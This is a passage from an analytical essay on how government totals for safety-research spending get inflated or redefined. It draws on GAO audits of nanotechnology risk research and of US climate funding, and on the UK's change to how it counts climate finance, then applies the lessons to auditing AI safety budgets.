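Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant. They received an estimated $12.8 million in 2006, 19% of the $68 million the government had cited for risk research in the strategy. Including the next grade down, the substantially relevant projects, more than doubles the total to $28.9 million.

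This 19% and the 82% of spending that passed the audit can both be right, because Maynard started from a longer list and a larger total. The government had compiled that list to show all the research that might help with risk, and Maynard agreed that every project on it had some relevance. Maynard objected that the government hadn't graded the projects or published an amount for each one, which made the $68 million "highly misleading".

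Even a strict count involves debatable choices. Among the highly relevant projects, the second-largest amount, $948,159, went to a program on "border asthma", and the list also includes work on single-photon detectors. A reviewer who read only the titles might have left both out. Maynard counted research that applied to particles from any source as well as research on engineered ones, which may explain why the asthma program is on the list.

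Maynard also searched beyond the government's list and found $20.4 million of highly relevant research in 2006. The government's list had therefore missed about $7.6 million of this research, and it included more than 180 less relevant projects. A safety total can also be wrong because it omits relevant work, so correcting it may mean adding projects as well as removing them.

### The 2012 audit and the growth rate

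Reported spending on nanotechnology risks rose from about $38 million in fiscal 2006 to $90 million in 2010. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) describes a second review, of 236 projects at seven agencies. For 43 of them, or 18%, it was "not clear" that the research was primarily about risk. Those projects accounted for $15.5 million out of $91.4 million, or 17% of the money.

The auditors were more cautious this time and didn't declare any project misclassified. Two analysts judged each project separately, discussed their disagreements and asked agencies about the doubtful cases. They called the process "inherently subjective". "Not clear" is a weaker verdict than the one in 2008, so the two rates of 18% don't prove that reporting was equally bad in both years.

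If the overstated share was similar in both years, though, the growth is real, because a constant share cancels out of a growth rate. Taking 18% off the 2006 figure and 17% off the 2010 figure leaves about $31 million and $75 million, so spending still grew about 2.4 times.

Five agencies appear in both audits, so the project data allow a better check. The table shows what those agencies reported to the auditors and how much of it was clearly for research on risk.

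| Agency | 2006, reported | 2006, clearly risk | 2010, reported | 2010, clearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | $3.6m | $3.6m | $17.6m | $16.9m |
| NIH | $5.6m | $5.6m | $27.7m | $26.4m |
| NIOSH | $4.3m | $4.2m | $9.8m | $9.7m |
| NIST | $2.4m | $2.4m | $3.4m | $1.6m |
| NSF | $21.1m | $14.7m | $27.1m | $17.1m |
| **Total** | **$37.0m** | **$30.5m** | **$85.6m** | **$71.7m** |

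Reported spending at these agencies grew by 131%, and spending that was clearly on risk grew by 135%. About $8 million of the NIH money in 2010 came from a temporary economic stimulus law. Without that $8 million, both totals still roughly doubled.

The growth rates for individual agencies are much less reliable. NSF's reported spending rose by 28%, but the part clearly spent on risk rose by only 16%. NIST reported a rise of 42%, but the part clearly spent on risk fell by a third. Some of the doubtful projects in 2010 were on instruments and measurement, which is NIST's specialty and had its own category, so the fall at NIST could come from stricter judgments about borderline work. The totals were more reliable partly because most of the growth was at NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency, where the auditors found few problems.

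The official rise from $38 million to $90 million also spans a change in which agencies were counted. The initiative's budget reports had no nanotechnology figures for the FDA or the Consumer Product Safety Commission before 2009. The two agencies reported $5.8 million of risk research to the auditors for 2010, about 11% of the official rise. Some of that research may have been new, but the FDA had been doing such research since at least 2004.

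The auditors asked whether each project was about risk, so a ten-year-old toxicology program would have passed. Neither audit was designed to find out how much of the money was new. The 18% is therefore the share of the total that went to unrelated or doubtful work. To measure rebadging, the auditors would also have had to check when each project began and how officials had described its funding.

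### Climate spending in the United States

Definitions of US climate spending changed between years, which made growth harder to establish. The White House budget office reported that federal climate funding rose from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, an increase of 116%, or 55% after inflation. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) concludes that it was unclear whether funding had increased that much.

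The largest yearly increase in technology funding was $918 million, between 2002 and 2003. About 47% of it came from accounts that the budget office hadn't listed before, such as $152 million at NASA for work that included reducing aircraft emissions. The rest came from two existing Energy Department accounts whose definitions the budget office had widened. The nuclear energy account rose from $32 million to $257 million, and the account for fusion, hydrogen and carbon capture rose from $35 million to $298 million.

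So almost all of that year's rise came from accounts that were either new to the report or more broadly defined. Some of the money may still have been new. Officials told GAO that the added accounts included both new and existing programs, but the budget office hadn't published how much went to each. They also said that the current administration considered nuclear programs part of its climate work and the previous one hadn't, so an existing reactor research program could have been counted as climate spending because the administration changed.

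The budget office also stopped separating programs mainly about climate from those that helped with it indirectly. In 2001 it had listed $810 million for energy conservation, including $191 million for indirect programs such as grants to insulate poor people's homes. By 2003 it gave a single figure of $880 million, so readers could no longer subtract the indirect programs.

A second office reported only on climate science, and its totals mostly agreed with the budget office's. But it used seven ways of dividing them between 1993 and 2004 and didn't explain how each related to the last, so readers could follow only total science spending through the whole period, not spending on any one subject.

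GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) examines 533 programs at six agencies that received most of the reported climate funding. Only 18 of the programs had climate change as their primary purpose, and they accounted for about 6% of the climate funding those agencies reported for 2017. The rest went to programs with several goals, such as nuclear energy research.

Calling that 94% mislabeled would be wrong, because the budget office never limited its climate total to programs whose primary purpose was climate. The nanotechnology figures, by contrast, were supposed to include only research whose primary purpose was to study risk. Nuclear reactors reduce emissions even if Congress funded the research for other reasons. The 6% figure is still useful because someone who read that the government spent $13.2 billion on climate change in 2017 might have assumed that most of it went to dedicated climate programs.

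### The UK's change to climate finance

In 2023 the British government widened its definition of climate finance while it was trying to meet a spending target. It had promised in 2019 to spend £11.6 billion on helping developing countries deal with climate change over the five years to March 2026. The new method counted a fixed share of humanitarian aid to the countries most vulnerable to climate change, and more of the money the UK pays into development banks and its own development investment company.

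The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the watchdog for British aid, estimated in 2024 that the new method would add about £1.7 billion, or 15% of the £11.6 billion target, to the reported total without any additional spending. Spending that exactly met the target under the new method would have totaled about £9.9 billion under the old one.

The government argued that other donors already counted such spending. That may be a good reason to use the new method, and food aid after a drought is plainly related to climate. But the government had set its target under a narrower definition, so the change let it meet the target with less new spending. A ministry that promised to double its AI safety spending by a certain date would have the same incentive to redefine safety shortly before the deadline.

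### Why the totals were wrong

Vague guidance was the main cause in nanotechnology. The only written guidance in 2010 was a short definition of each category, and agencies interpreted the definitions differently. NSF officials told GAO that they counted a project if it had some relevance to risk, although the definition required risk to be the main subject. NIOSH and the FDA counted essentially everything they did on nanotechnology because protecting people was their mission. As a result, FDA research on whether a drug worked could count as safety research. NIH searched for its projects by keyword and missed part of one because the text didn't contain the keywords.

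Agencies also reported their own spending, and nobody routinely checked the details. For the yearly nanotechnology reports, they sent the White House budget office a total for each category, without a list of projects. For climate spending, Congress required the budget office to produce each report within 45 days of the President's budget being submitted, which officials said limited their ability to analyze what agencies sent them. A 2011 GAO review suggested that agencies still weren't interpreting the methods for defining and reporting climate funding consistently.

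In climate spending the definitions also changed, which made the growth figures unreliable as well as the level.

### Which remedies worked

Auditors and outside critics proposed three main remedies: written criteria for what to count, published lists of projects, and clear explanations of any changes to the counting method, with figures for past years recalculated using the new method.

| Remedy | Where someone proposed it | Did the government adopt it? | What happened |
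|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Nanotechnology, 2008 | No | Auditors found a similar share of doubtful projects in 2010 |
| Published project lists | Nanotechnology, 2008 | Partly, without amounts | An outsider could check the total, but only by estimating the amounts |
| Explained changes and comparable past years | US climate spending, 2005 | Yes, from 2006 | Years became easier to compare, but the total remained very broad |

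In 2008 GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance on reporting risk research. The office generally agreed with the findings and said it would review how agencies were responding to the existing guidance. By February 2012 it had issued no new guidance, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The error rate was similar in 2010, as one would expect if nothing had changed. But nobody tried written criteria, so there is no evidence of how much they would have helped.

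They might have helped most at NSF, which applied a looser test than the official one. They would have helped less with a project on, say, the safety and effectiveness of a new drug, where an official has to decide which purpose comes first. Clear rules for splitting a project's funding between categories could have resolved some of these cases. NIST and NSF already split some projects this way, while NIH's policy was to put each project or subproject entirely in one category.

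The evidence for project lists is stronger, since each of the three nanotechnology reviews depended on one. The auditors had to request theirs from the agencies. The government published the list that Maynard used, but left out the amounts. A bill before the House committee in 2008 would have created a public database of projects, and Maynard called any assessment without public data on each project "worthless". That is too strong, because a total can be accurate even if nobody can check it. But without a list, outsiders can't identify mislabeled projects such as the water filters.

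The climate recommendations were more successful. In its April 2006 report, the White House budget office kept the categories and definitions of earlier years, explained reporting changes in footnotes, and added a summary table covering 2003 to 2007. The climate science office also settled on one format. GAO closed all of its 2005 recommendations as implemented. Congress had helped by citing the audit and requiring the budget office to report budget authority, obligations and expenditures. Officials could no longer report only one of these measures without saying which it was.

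These changes made different years comparable, but they didn't narrow what counted as climate spending, as the 6% figure for 2017 shows. They were also useful only as long as the government kept publishing reports. According to GAO, as of January 2026 the budget office hadn't sent Congress a climate funding report since the April 2018 audit.

The outcomes may have differed partly because of who had to act. The budget office could add footnotes to its own report. Better nanotechnology criteria would have required agencies with different missions to agree on what counted as risk research, and the initiative had no authority over their budgets. Two later nanotechnology recommendations, on performance targets and on estimating research costs, also needed agencies to cooperate, and GAO closed both as not implemented.

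### How far the rates apply to AI safety

The nanotechnology rate of 18% is unsuitable as a standard discount for AI safety budgets. It comes from a spending total with a written definition and only a few reporting agencies. Even within that total, the share of doubtful money in 2010 ranged from zero at the Consumer Product Safety Commission to more than half at NIST, so the average is a poor guide to any one program.

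The boundary of AI safety is also more disputed. People argued about which nanotechnology projects were mainly about risk, but they broadly agreed that the risk was harm to health or the environment from the materials. There is no such agreement about AI safety, so two auditors could read the same list of AI grants and reach very different totals without either making a mistake. Maynard's results are a better guide to this problem than the official audits because they show how much the total depends on which grades are counted.

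The most useful distinction to carry over is between studying a technology's risks and using the technology to reduce other risks. The nanotechnology auditors rejected water filters because the filters dealt with pollution, not the dangers of nanomaterials. The same test would raise questions about the two cyber projects and the biosecurity initiative in the UK's October 2026 package. These mostly defend against other threats and make up £295 million of the £415 million listed under AI Security. An auditor might still accept part of that money as protection against attacks that AI makes easier, a justification with no close equivalent in the nanotechnology cases.

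The findings on growth carry over only if the rules and the agencies covered stay the same. Even then, if a few agencies account for most of the increase, an analyst should check those first.

An audit of AI safety spending wouldn't have to be very large. For the 2012 nanotechnology review, two analysts read the descriptions of 236 projects. AI auditors could apply a narrow and a broad definition to each project and publish both totals. They would also need to check whether each project continues an existing program, which the nanotechnology auditors had no reason to do.
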